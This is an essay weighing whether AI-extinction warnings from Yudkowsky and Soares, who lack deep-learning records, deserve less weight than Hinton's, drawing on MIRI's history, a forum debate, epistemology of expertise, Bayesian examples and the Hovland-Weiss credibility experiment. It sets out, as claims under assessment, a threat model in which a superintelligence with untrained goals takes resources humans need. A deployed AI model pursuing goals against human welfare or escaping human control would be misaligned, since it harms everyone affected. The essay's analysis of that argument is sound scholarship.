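# The credibility of AI risk advocates who no longer do technical machine-learning work

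## Who the advocates are and what counts as technical work

Public warnings that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction come from people with very different careers. Some spent decades building neural networks, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Others stopped doing technical research or never published experiments on neural networks. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most insistent advocates of halting advanced AI. Machine-learning researchers and policymakers may take such people less seriously because of their careers. Whether these audiences do so is a separate question from whether the evidence justifies it.

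Suppose two people warn a legislator, in the same words, that companies are racing to build machines they will not be able to control and that governments should stop them. One has done neural-network research for forty years. The other has thought and written about machine intelligence for twenty years but has never published a result about a working network. If the legislator gives the second speaker's warning less weight, she is applying a *credibility discount*, which is a reduction in the weight an audience gives the same claim because of who makes it. She might apply the discount unfairly, or fail to apply one that a speaker deserves.

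Two terms are central to the warnings. *Superintelligence* means an AI system that exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend; MIT Sloan describes the problem as ensuring that AI does what humans want. *Technical machine-learning work* means building, training, testing or mathematically analysing learning systems, with results others can check. The requirement that others can check the results matters a good deal in the case of Yudkowsky and Soares.

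### What MIRI used to do

Both men work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. Soares is its president. MIRI (2025) describes its past as technical research from 2000 to about 2022, followed by a turn to raising the alarm. Its January 2024 strategy update gives a fuller history, in which research was clearly the priority for only about a decade. The founders at first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and in better reasoning. Alignment research was its main focus from 2013 to 2020.

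MIRI's research was also unusual. Its first agenda, in 2014, was called "agent foundations". In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) described the agenda's subject as reasoning systems that have no sharp boundary with their environment, are smaller than it, and have to reason about themselves. Textbook models of an agent assume most of these difficulties away. The results he claimed for MIRI included new decision theories (formal accounts of how an agent should choose) and logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The purpose was "deconfusion", which Soares explained as reaching the point where one can think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. The work would not tell an engineer how to build a safe system, and MIRI did not intend it to. Yudkowsky compared the situation to that of a civilisation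 trying to land on the Moon before it has calculus or Newtonian mechanics.

In 2017 MIRI added a second line of work, which, unlike the first, involved writing software. Its researchers wanted new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by gradually adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. They wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. The work was experimental in a sense, but its aim was to avoid the methods on which modern AI runs. Soares wrote that the algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon, and he guessed that most people elsewhere would regard the work as "of academic interest but of no practical interest".

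They would have had trouble forming any view of it, because MIRI had a policy of keeping most of it unpublished. The condition that others can check the results matters here because an outsider cannot tell whether five years of secret research was excellent or poor, and so cannot fairly give it much credit.

Soares reported in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not say whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The public write-ups of that year were mostly theoretical too. Scott Garrabrant developed "Cartesian frames", a new formal way of dividing a situation into an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed "infra-Bayesianism", a framework for reasoning when the truth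 may lie outside every hypothesis under consideration.

Some of MIRI's work was closer to mainstream machine learning. Infra-Bayesianism draws on learning theory, so it arguably counts as mathematical analysis of learning systems. Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI research associate, worked with three DeepMind researchers on how an agent can manipulate the process by which it learns its goals. Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. MIRI also recruited at one point for a machine-learning agenda separate from agent foundations. Still, its public research was overwhelmingly theory. Yudkowsky and Soares no longer do technical work, but they were not experimentalists when they did, so critics who say their hands-on knowledge of neural networks is out of date are assuming they once had up-to-date knowledge of that kind.

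### From research to advocacy

MIRI scaled back its alignment research in 2021 and 2022 while its leaders looked for a better plan. Its spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was at its largest, to $5.4 million in 2022. MIRI changed direction in 2023 and announced the change in its January 2024 update, which set out three objectives. The first was policy, meaning an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The second was communications, mainly as a means to the policy goal. The third was research, which MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, expected to rank below the other two.

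MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) summarized the reasoning: MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to slow or stop AI development. Bourgon gave further reasons. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. The public had also reacted better than they expected; an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* in March 2023 had the highest traffic on the magazine's site for a week. Opinion within machine learning had shifted too, and Bourgon thought that public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural-network research, had been pivotal. MIRI's leadership therefore gave part of the credit for its political opening to two men with the kind of technical record that its own spokesmen lack.

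One colleague at MIRI disagreed with the new order of priorities. In a dissenting note to the update, this colleague argued that MIRI's comparative advantage was in research and that it should hire more empirical researchers. The colleague thought that government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies needed technical arguments, ideally with empirical grounding, and that these were scarcer than public communication built on philosophical arguments. This is one person's judgement about persuasion, with no data behind it, but it shows that someone inside MIRI was worried about credibility well before any reviewer raised the issue.

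At the end of June 2024, MIRI's agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left to continue their work as independent researchers. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, no longer expected this kind of work to yield significant results in the time available. Senior staff had considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as a separate group with restricted funding, but decided that parting ways made more sense.

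Someone who sincerely concludes that a research programme cannot finish before a catastrophe has good reason to abandon it and warn others, so we would expect an honest believer to leave research. A sceptic will answer that people who failed to solve a problem are poorly placed to call it unsolvable, particularly when their approach bypassed the methods everyone else was using. Soares himself is unsure why the 2017 project failed, which leaves room for both views.

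Gretta Duleba, then communications manager at MIRI, published the plan for the new work on 29 May 2024. The objective was to convince the major powers to shut down worldwide development of frontier AI systems, the most capable ones at any given time. The main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by their advisers, especially those with a background in national security, and then the general public. Duleba also hoped to keep talking to deeply technical people, because only they could hold MIRI's arguments to a high standard. She did not expect to win over a supermajority of the broader class of officially recognisable AI experts, and did not think MIRI needed to.

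Duleba also accepted that some people might discount MIRI or stop inviting its staff in the short term. The reason she had in mind was MIRI's bluntness. It had decided to state its full view in public and ignore advice to sound more moderate. This makes it harder to measure the effect of a thin research record, because an official who dismisses MIRI may be reacting to its advocates' careers or to being told that his children will die.

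She also gave two reasons why MIRI would not produce demonstrations of alarming AI behaviour, which might have supplied some of the missing empirical evidence. She said that such work did not play to MIRI's strengths, and that nobody could demonstrate the capabilities that most worried its staff until it was too late. If she is right about the second, the people most worried about superintelligence will always be short of direct experimental proof, whatever their training. They still need evidence about the earlier steps, such as how present systems acquire goals, and Duleba welcomed other groups' efforts to demonstrate precursors.

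In December 2025 MIRI was still supporting what it called a small amount of in-house technical alignment research. Its median budget projection for 2026 included $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, but that research is largely about governance. The Technical Governance Team has mostly studied questions such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power that frontier AI requires, and how an international halt might work. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists six new papers by the team for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main gatherings. Machine-learning researchers can read and criticise these papers, and writing a competent one on chip monitoring takes real technical knowledge. But they are policy research, and they offer little evidence about whether MIRI's staff understand how networks behave in training. Yudkowsky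 and Soares belong to the communications team, which had about seven full-time employees at the end of 2025, including them.

### The book and the halt it proposes

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding remotely like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". In their view, developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them, because training sets hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. Training favours systems that are good at achieving goals, but it does not let developers choose those goals, which will almost certainly leave no place for human welfare. A system far more capable than people would then take the resources that people need to live, and people would be unable to stop it. Yudkowsky and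 Soares therefore demand a *halt*, an internationally enforced stop to the development of more capable general AI, with a possible exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, gives an example of how this could work. States would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations and would report runs above 10²² to a new international agency before they begin. (SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, set its threshold for mandatory testing at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the treaty's limit.) States would also move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities. The drafters describe their numbers as best guesses and say that they are not policymakers.

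### Record and recency

People who criticise an advocate as "not technical" may mean either of two things. The advocate may lack a *deep-learning record*, which is a history of recognised contributions to neural-network research, whether or not the person still does any. Or the advocate may lack *recency*, which is how recently the person did technical work, regardless of how much. An eminent professor who retired ten years ago has a record but lacks recency, while a junior engineer who trains models at an AI company has recency but perhaps little or no record.

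| Who | Deep-learning record | Recency |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Not known for neural-network research; decision theory and alignment theory at MIRI | Alignment research no longer his focus by 2024; works in communications |
| Nate Soares | Not known for neural-network research; alignment theory and the 2017 search for an alternative to gradient descent | Alignment research no longer his focus by 2024; works in communications |
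| Geoffrey Hinton | Turing Award; Nobel Prize in Physics, 2024 | Left Google in 2023; sees his mission as warning, not research |
| Yoshua Bengio | Hinton credits him as "very instrumental" in developing the field | Not classified |
| A researcher who trains or tests models at an AI company | Varies with the person | Current, by the nature of the job |

The last row is an occupation rather than a person because only the job matters there. The table doesn't classify how recent Bengio's technical work is, because the comparison needs only one clear case of someone with a technical record but no recent technical work, and Hinton is that case.

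According to University of Toronto's *In his words*, Hinton shared the Nobel Prize with John Hopfield for work on Boltzmann machines and artificial neural networks, the research that led to current AI. He oversaw Google's research team in Toronto for ten years. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), Hinton, at 77, said he was "a bit old" for further research and that his mission was now to warn people about the risks. He also told Zhao that, contrary to the popular story, he did not quit Google in order to speak out. He had always planned to retire at 75 and only timed his departure so that he could speak freely.

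Hinton's case therefore helps separate the effect of recent technical work from that of a strong technical record. If audiences care mainly about recency, his warnings should lose weight for much the same reason as those of Yudkowsky and Soares. If they care about the record, they should keep listening to him, while the other two struggle to be heard. Hinton expected his record to matter. "It will make people take me more seriously," he said of the Nobel Prize, in University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows*. He may well be right, though this is slightly odd, since the prize taught him nothing new about AI.

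Most people with the freshest knowledge of frontier systems are paid by the companies that build them, which can count against them because audiences judge a speaker's trustworthiness as well as expertise. Fast Company Middle East reported Hinton's remark that his praise of Google would be "much more credible" once he no longer worked there, so leaving was an advantage for that particular claim.

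The comparison with Hinton has a weakness, however. Showing a credibility discount requires comparing people who say the same thing, and Hinton does not say quite what Yudkowsky and Soares say. At his Nobel press conference, he said that nobody knows whether people will be able to control machines more intelligent than themselves. He then asked for many of the best young researchers to work on safety, and for governments to make large companies provide the computing facilities. A company or a minister can agree to that more easily than to Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal to close down frontier development under international inspection. If Hinton is received more warmly, part of the reason may be that he asks for less.

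## When a warning should lose weight because of its author's record

A legislator who gives Yudkowsky's warning less weight than Hinton's may have a good reason for it. The most respectable reason is an argument with three premises:

1. Whether superintelligence would kill everyone depends on how deep learning works. (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers.)
2. Nobody can judge this without working knowledge of deep learning.
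3. The advocate lacks that knowledge.

If all of this is true, the advocate's warning deserves less weight than the same warning from someone who has the knowledge.

The conclusion applies to the warning as testimony, which a listener accepts partly because of who gave it, and not to the advocate's reasons. Someone able to check every step of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would not need to ask who wrote it. Most legislators can't do that and will take at least a few steps on trust, so for them the authors' record matters.

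Yarrow Bouchard and Duncan Sabien argued about these premises in the comments under MIRI's December 2025 fundraising appeal, on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good. Bouchard writes a blog, once helped run a university effective-altruism group, and has offered to bet that the AI industry is a bubble. Sabien, who works for MIRI, said he could not speak for Yudkowsky and "emphatically" did not understand everything Yudkowsky understands. The exchange was bad-tempered in places, but it is useful here because they disagreed about the premises and not only the conclusion.

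### Whether the architecture matters

Drawing on Clara Collier's review of the book, Bouchard complained that Yudkowsky worked out the core of MIRI's argument when he expected advanced AI to take a quite different form, and that the argument has hardly changed since. She thought MIRI should either explain why deep learning makes no difference to the argument or revise it.

Sabien replied that the conclusion had never depended on the architecture. As he understands Yudkowsky's view, any system capable enough to end all wars or invent longevity technology would be extremely hard to make safe, because it is many orders of magnitude easier to build a capable system that doesn't care about people than one that does. On this view, the problem exists whether programmers write the system by hand or grow it by training, but training makes it worse because the developers don't understand what they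 have grown. Sabien compared the situation to a game against Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human player. A spectator can't predict Stockfish's moves but can confidently predict that it will win.

The comparison is fair within limits, but we know what Stockfish will try to do because its programmers built it to win at chess. A critic can grant that a superintelligence working against humanity would defeat us and still doubt that training would produce one that works against humanity, a doubt the comparison doesn't address.

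Sabien also conceded something when he said that deep learning makes the problem worse, because if one feature of deep learning can raise the danger, another could lower it. Bouchard quoted Collier's suggestion that the most capable systems may pick up human values and ways of thinking because they learn from text that people wrote. Sabien called this badly wrong and said the book's online supplement deals with it exhaustively. He may be right, but checking requires a reader to examine what networks learn from human writing, which is a question about deep learning.

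Another commenter in the thread under MIRI's appeal focused on the strength of the claim. Plenty of people would agree that superintelligence will be hard to make safe, but MIRI's position is that building it would almost certainly kill everyone, and that could be false in many ways. The machine might strike a bargain with people, or it might care about nothing and behave like a tool. The commenter thought that MIRI could rule out these possibilities only with details of how real systems work. Sabien denied that he had described anything milder than the book's position and warned against relying on what one can imagine.

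The book's wording supports the commenter, because Yudkowsky and Soares limit their prediction to superintelligence built with something like current techniques. Some steps in their argument require very little technical knowledge. Few researchers would dispute that nobody can read a large network's numbers the way a programmer reads code. Whether a far more capable system could take the resources people need is a question about power, which a general may be able to judge as well as a computer scientist. The hard step is from the claim that developers do not choose an AI's goals to the claim that those goals will almost certainly leave no place for human welfare, and it depends heavily on how training shapes behaviour. The premise that the danger depends on deep learning therefore applies to the book's near-certainty, but much less to the milder claim that superintelligence would be dangerous.

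### What kind of knowledge it takes

"Working knowledge" could mean two things. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do a field's work and add to it, from *interactional expertise*, fluency in a field without the ability to contribute to it. People acquire this fluency by talking with practitioners for a long time. Collins spent decades among the physicists who look for gravitational waves. He could not have built a detector, but when he and a physicist answered the same questions about the subject in a test, most of the specialists who compared the answers could not tell which were his.

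If fluency is enough for judging a claim about deep learning, the absence of published experiments doesn't settle much. It matters more whether Yudkowsky and Soares can talk to people who train networks without making mistakes those people would notice. Bouchard pointed out that Yudkowsky has no training or research experience in deep learning, but her more serious charge was that he struggles with its basic concepts, and that some specialists have said so. In the thread under MIRI's appeal, she argued that he has made alignment his life's work, so he has had plenty of time to learn the subject and ought to be able to explain and defend a technical argument in it. Good answers to specialists' questions would largely answer this complaint, since it is about his fluency.

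Fluency probably has limits, because people who train models learn things that seldom reach print, such as which published results disappear when someone repeats the experiment with slightly different settings. That experience might well help someone judge how easily a model acquires a goal its developers did not intend, but it would be little help in judging whether China and the United States could enforce a treaty.

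Even people who do technical machine-learning work may be poor judges of AI risk. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance. This can't hold for every subject, since an engineer's opinion about whether a bridge will stand is worth more than a passer-by's. It is more plausible where experts don't find out whether they were right, as with superintelligence, which nobody has yet observed. If expertise adds little here, neither a professor of machine learning nor someone like Yudkowsky, who has thought about AI for twenty years, has a special claim to be believed. Mizrahi's evidence is a reason to distrust very confident predictions from anyone.

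### Which field is the relevant one

The argument for a discount assumes that deep learning is the field that matters. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) calls it *epistemic trespassing* when experts in one field pass judgement on questions in another where they lack expertise. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning (2018) give the example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who championed the health benefits of vitamin C although medical experts denied them.

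Yudkowsky may not be a good parallel to Pauling, because many questions are what Ballantyne calls "hybridized", meaning that answering them takes evidence and techniques from two or more fields. *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* gives the example of how best to move America's electricity grids to renewable power. An infrastructure engineer knows more about this than a layperson, but she would still be trespassing if she answered it alone, because the answer also requires climatology and other subjects.

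Whether AI will cause human extinction is clearly a hybridized question, one that requires expertise from several fields. Machine learning covers how training shapes a system's goals. Safety research covers whether safety methods that work on today's models would still work on a system cleverer than its testers. Politics covers whether rival companies and governments would hold back, and forecasting covers how to put a probability on the whole sequence. Hinton won his prizes for work in one of these fields, machine learning. He trespasses on the others when he estimates the chance of extinction, and so does a machine-learning professor who calls the fear ridiculous.

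If safety research is the relevant field, Yudkowsky's record is hard to judge. He has worked in it about as long as anyone, which might even give his warnings extra weight, but long experience is good evidence of expertise only where a field has results that most of its members accept. Theoretical alignment research has few, and MIRI's leaders themselves lost hope in some of their main lines of work. An outsider would have trouble identifying the real experts in alignment.

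In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a critical reply to Ballantyne, Noahpinion complains that Ballantyne never really deals with who gets to decide who is a trespasser. One of Ballantyne's examples is the biologist Richard Dawkins writing about religion, and Noahpinion finds it highly questionable that Dawkins was trespassing. In AI, similarly, machine-learning researchers who class extinction as a machine-learning question make themselves the final authority on it. MIRI's staff do much the same when they class it as a question about powerful minds in general, the subject they have studied longest.

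Trespassing isn't always wrong. Ballantyne allows that people can answer a hybridized question reliably and responsibly if they draw on resources from all the fields involved, for instance by collaborating. Levy and Varley go further in *Mind the guardrails*, arguing that trespassers can defend themselves more often than most philosophers have recognised, by showing that they have the relevant skills and evidence. They add that trespassers also need a refined sense of how and to whom to defer, which means taking others' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously.

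This suggests that it is fairer to judge an advocate by whether he has changed or qualified any claims because specialists objected than by his list of publications. By Bouchard's account, MIRI would fail this test. She wrote that Yudkowsky and his colleagues usually respond to criticism by flying into a rage and trying to humiliate the critic, though Sabien said that this seemed false. A legislator's staff could look into it by reading a few of Yudkowsky's replies to technical critics, which wouldn't require knowing how to train a network.

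Some criticism doesn't require judging questions outside one's expertise. Ballantyne notes that Socrates could often draw out contradictions in what the leading men of Athens said, and that this may take no expertise in their subjects. Sabien's complaint that the optimists have no concrete plan for controlling a superintelligence is similar. Anyone can ask a company for its plan and notice if there isn't one. Judging an actual plan is harder, and a critic's lack of technical knowledge matters there.

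### Whether the advocates lack the knowledge

A legislator who wants to know whether Yudkowsky understands deep learning faces a problem that Plato discussed. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes it as that of a novice who must choose between two rival experts and has no opinions of her own about the subject that she trusts. He defines an expert as someone who possesses a substantial body of truths in some domain and can use them to answer new questions correctly. He distinguishes this from having a reputation for expertise, which only requires that many people believe someone is an expert.

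Goldman gives an example of how facts about a speaker can undermine testimony. You are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of the passing cars. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Bouchard is in effect comparing Yudkowsky to the blindfolded man. The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because anyone can read the literature on neural networks, whereas the blindfolded man has no way of finding out about the cars.

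For the novice's choice Goldman considers five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the rivals give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the rivals by people who are competent to judge their expertise, including appraisals that take the form of degrees and other credentials
- the rivals' interests and biases
- their track records

MIRI has made many arguments, and they are the obvious place to begin. But a novice may be unable to judge their premises, and may end up judging which speaker answers objections more smoothly. A speaker can be good at that because he is right or because he has had a lot of practice.

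Track records look more promising, since a novice can sometimes check a prediction she couldn't have made. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether the sky goes dark that day. Nobody could check a prediction of extinction this way, so the only useful evidence is an advocate's other work and predictions about earlier steps. A reader of MIRI's appeal asked which of its past projects had succeeded and how it knew. Sabien's personal view was that the agent foundations research and the book were clear successes, and that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. He admitted that he couldn't offer comparisons that would help an outsider judge future projects. His answer was candid, but it was an employee's assessment of his own organisation, and the reader had asked for something he could verify.

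### What Hinton's agreement is worth

Bouchard and Sabien disagreed about what Hinton's view of Yudkowsky shows about Yudkowsky's expertise. Sabien said that plenty of respected figures, including many who disagree with Yudkowsky, think he knows enough to be worth listening to. He gave the example of Hinton, who, he said, has reservations but doesn't dismiss Yudkowsky for lacking some particular technical expertise. Bouchard answered that, as far as she knew, Hinton had commented only on Yudkowsky's high-level claims about risk and never on his grasp of deep learning. She asked Sabien to name a prominent specialist who had vouched for that grasp.

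She is right that agreeing with a conclusion doesn't show that the person who reached it is qualified. Two people can agree that a patient is seriously ill when only one of them can read the scan. MIRI lists Bengio among the scientists who endorsed the book, and an endorsement comes closer to vouching for the authors. But people recommend books for many reasons, and calling a book worth reading is a much weaker claim than saying its authors understand neural networks.

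This may not matter much to the legislator, however, because she wants to know whether the danger is real. If Hinton, whose technical knowledge is not in doubt, thinks AI might escape human control, she can rely on him without deciding whether Yudkowsky is competent. But she can't use Hinton to support the parts of Yudkowsky's position that Hinton doesn't share. Hinton's uncertainty about whether people could stay in control is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't support the claim that everyone will almost certainly die. To accept that claim, she would have to rely on Yudkowsky's own understanding of deep learning.

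Bouchard had to withdraw some evidence of her own. She had claimed, from memory of a Facebook group discussion, that as late as 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky still thought symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules, was a likelier route to general intelligence than deep learning. Another commenter replied that this seemed to be made up, and quoted a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky rejected traditional symbolic systems. On 18 January 2026 Bouchard added a note to her comments under MIRI's appeal. She had found the old Facebook comments and realized that she had misremembered important details of exchanges with Yudkowsky and with Rob Bensinger of MIRI, so she asked readers to treat her recollections as unreliable. Her main question doesn't depend on the Facebook discussion. She has also put it more simply on the same forum, asking why ideas about hand-coded AI should still apply to deep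 learning.

Yudkowsky and Soares lack contributory expertise in deep learning, and nobody in the exchange claimed otherwise. It is less clear whether they have interactional expertise. Bouchard reports that some specialists think Yudkowsky lacks it, and the one specialist Sabien named in reply has not, as far as she knows, addressed the point.

### How much less weight

Even if all three premises are true of some advocate, the conclusion is vague, because "less weight" could mean slightly less or almost none. Probability theory makes it more precise. A warning's weight depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. A listener updates her opinion by multiplying her prior odds by this ratio.

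Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. She then hears a warning from a selective source, someone who would warn with probability 80% if the danger were real and 20% if it were not. In 1,000 situations like hers, 100 would be dangerous and 900 would not. The source would warn in 80 of the dangerous ones and 180 of the harmless ones. Since 80 of those 260 warnings would be correct, her estimate should rise from 10% to about 31%.

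Suppose the warning comes from a habitual source, who would warn with probability 98% if the danger were real and 90% if it were not. He warns in 98 of the 100 dangerous situations and 810 of the 900 harmless ones. Only 98 of his 908 warnings are correct, so her estimate rises from 10% to about 11%. He misses fewer real dangers than the selective source does, but she learns almost nothing from his warning, because he would probably have given it even if the danger were not real.

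The table adds three more invented cases. In two of them the speaker is a researcher at an AI company, who reassures the legislator in one and warns her in the other.

| Invented source | What the legislator hears | Chance of this if the danger is real | Chance of this if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate goes from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective source | A warning | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |
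| Habitual source | A warning | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 11% |
| Habitual source | No warning | 2% | 10% | 0.2 | 2% |
| Company researcher | Reassurance | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 8% |
| Company researcher | A warning | 30% | 10% | 3 | 25% |

Technical knowledge isn't itself part of this calculation, and matters only if it helps a source tell real dangers from imaginary ones. It may well help, because someone who can't follow the research might miss evidence that a danger isn't real and keep warning about it. A deep-learning record is therefore a rough guide to how well a source can make this distinction, but direct knowledge of that ability would be much more useful to the legislator.

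Bouchard complains that Yudkowsky kept the same conclusion after the technology changed completely, which amounts to calling him a habitual source, one who warns whether or not there is any danger. His consistency alone doesn't establish this serious charge. If the danger comes from capability itself, as Sabien says, a perfectly reliable source would also have warned about both kinds of AI. It would help to know what Yudkowsky would have expected to see by now if he were wrong, and whether he would have noticed it. An advocate who can answer these questions deserves more weight than one who can't, whatever either has published.

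If the source who habitually warns stopped warning, however, the legislator's estimate in the example would fall from 10% to about 2%. Someone who discounts an advocate's warnings because he always gives them should give it a lot of weight if he changes his mind.

### Who pays the speaker

The rows about the company researcher show the effect of a conflict of interest. His reassurance moves the legislator only from 10% to 8%, because he is paid to build AI and is likely to reassure people even if the danger is real. A warning from him moves her from 10% to 25%, since he has reasons not to give one. It would move her less if she suspected he gained from it, perhaps because talk of danger makes his employer's products sound powerful.

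Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) are a real case. They first published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an attack on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, on the website of their company, Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. They begin by saying that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. People in that position would probably have published a rebuttal whether or not the critics were right, so Barnett and colleagues' disagreement with MIRI is weak evidence. Their arguments may still be good, and a reader who can follow them should judge them on their merits, as with Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

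The advocates have interests too. Bouchard and Sabien were arguing below an appeal by MIRI for $6 million, with a further target of $10 million. Bouchard told Sabien that she couldn't reasonably expect him to agree with her, because he would most likely lose his job if he did. She offered no evidence of this, but employees defend their employers about as predictably as companies defend their products. Sabien had said openly that he works for MIRI, so readers can take his interest into account.

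Interests can be personal as well as financial. Yudkowsky has held his view in public for over twenty years, and if he gave it up he would lose a reputation as well as a salary. A researcher who has spent a career building neural networks would find it painful to decide that the work may end in disaster. There is no obvious way to tell which pressure is stronger. A legislator who counts MIRI's interests against it but ignores the shares and salaries at AI companies is taking a side without looking at the evidence.

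### Counting the experts

Sabien advised people who must defer to others, because they can't evaluate the question themselves, not to dismiss Yudkowsky just because some experts think little of him. You can usually find someone with credentials who will say almost anything, he argued, so they should look at the balance of opinion in the field, which he described as fairly split. He did not find that split reassuring. Nuclear physicists understand their field well enough that they don't disagree wildly about what will happen inside a reactor, so he concluded that if AI experts disagree that much about whether an invention will kill everyone, nobody understands it very well.

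This is sensible advice, but it doesn't support the book's conclusion. Someone who defers to a divided field should end up with a middling probability that everyone will die, well short of certainty. That may be enough to justify action, since few people would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. Sabien also objected that critics put the whole burden of proof on those who say the technology is dangerous, when its builders ought to show that building it is a good idea. He has a point about how to act under uncertainty, but it doesn't raise the probability. A legislator can discount Yudkowsky's confidence heavily and still find that the remaining risk justifies strong measures. Whether those should include a halt depends on its downsides and whether it would work.

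Expert opinions are worth counting only if the experts have examined the question, and with some independence. Another commenter in the thread said that anyone paying attention between 2005 and 2015 could see that the risk mattered, although most experts at the time thought superintelligence too remote to worry about. Goldman points out that a follower who would believe a guru's claim whether it was true or false adds nothing to the guru's word. Ten people who fear AI because they trust Yudkowsky therefore count as one warning, and ten engineers who are relaxed about it because their chief scientist is relaxed count as one reassurance.

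The count can also mislead when alarmed researchers leave the field. In a second invented example, 30 of a field's 100 researchers become alarmed about extinction. Fifteen of them decide that research is no longer the best use of their time and leave for advocacy. The alarmed share of the field then falls from 30% to about 18% (15 of the remaining 85), even though nobody has changed their mind and the evidence about the danger is the same.

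This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the thing being studied affects who is observed. A journalist who surveys the field after the departures will find that only about one researcher in six is worried. If she surveys the advocates instead, she will find that all of them are. To recover the original 30%, she would have to survey everyone who worked in the field on a date before the departures, wherever they work now. More alarming evidence could make the distortion worse. If 25 of the 30 worried researchers had left, under 7% of those who stayed would be worried.

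A rule of listening only to people who currently do technical work would therefore exclude some people because of their opinions. This applies to a researcher who leaves an AI company to campaign. It applies less to Yudkowsky and Soares, who never belonged to mainstream machine learning. Their fears may still help explain why they have published little technical work, because people who think a technology could kill everyone have a reason not to help develop it, and MIRI kept much of its research secret. Their lack of publications is thus weaker evidence of incompetence than it would be for an ordinary computer scientist, but they still lack the knowledge they would have gained by doing the experiments.

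## Experiments that change who delivers the message

Hinton asks for less than Yudkowsky does, and the two men also differ in fame, manner and institution, so a warmer reception for Hinton wouldn't show that Yudkowsky's record hurts his credibility.

To test whether an author's identity affects readers' opinions, researchers can write one text, put different authors' names or descriptions on it, and give each version to a randomly chosen group of readers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in their prior opinions, education and patience, and everyone reads the same words. If the groups' opinions then differ by more than chance would produce, what they were told about the author must be the cause. An experiment that changes the text along with the author can't show this. Asking people whom they trust can't show it either, because someone may rate professors highly in a questionnaire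 but ignore who wrote an article.

### The classic experiment

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Hovland and Weiss (1951, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*) gave Yale history students short articles on four current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Each article came in two versions, one arguing yes and one arguing no, with much the same facts in both. Some students read a version attributed to a source that most of them trusted, and others read it attributed to a source that most of them distrusted. For submarines, the sources were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students rated trustworthy, and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% rated trustworthy. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards, and four weeks later.

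The table gives the net change straight after reading, which is the percentage of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position minus the percentage in which a student moved away.

| Topic | Trusted source | Net change | Distrusted source | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling antihistamines without prescription | A medical journal | 22.6% | A mass-circulation picture magazine | 13.3% |
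| Atomic submarines | Oppenheimer | 36.0% | *Pravda* | 0.0% |
| Blame for the steel shortage | A planning board's bulletin | 22.9% | A right-wing columnist | −3.8% |
| The future of cinemas | *Fortune* | 12.9% | A film-gossip columnist | 16.7% |
| All four | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

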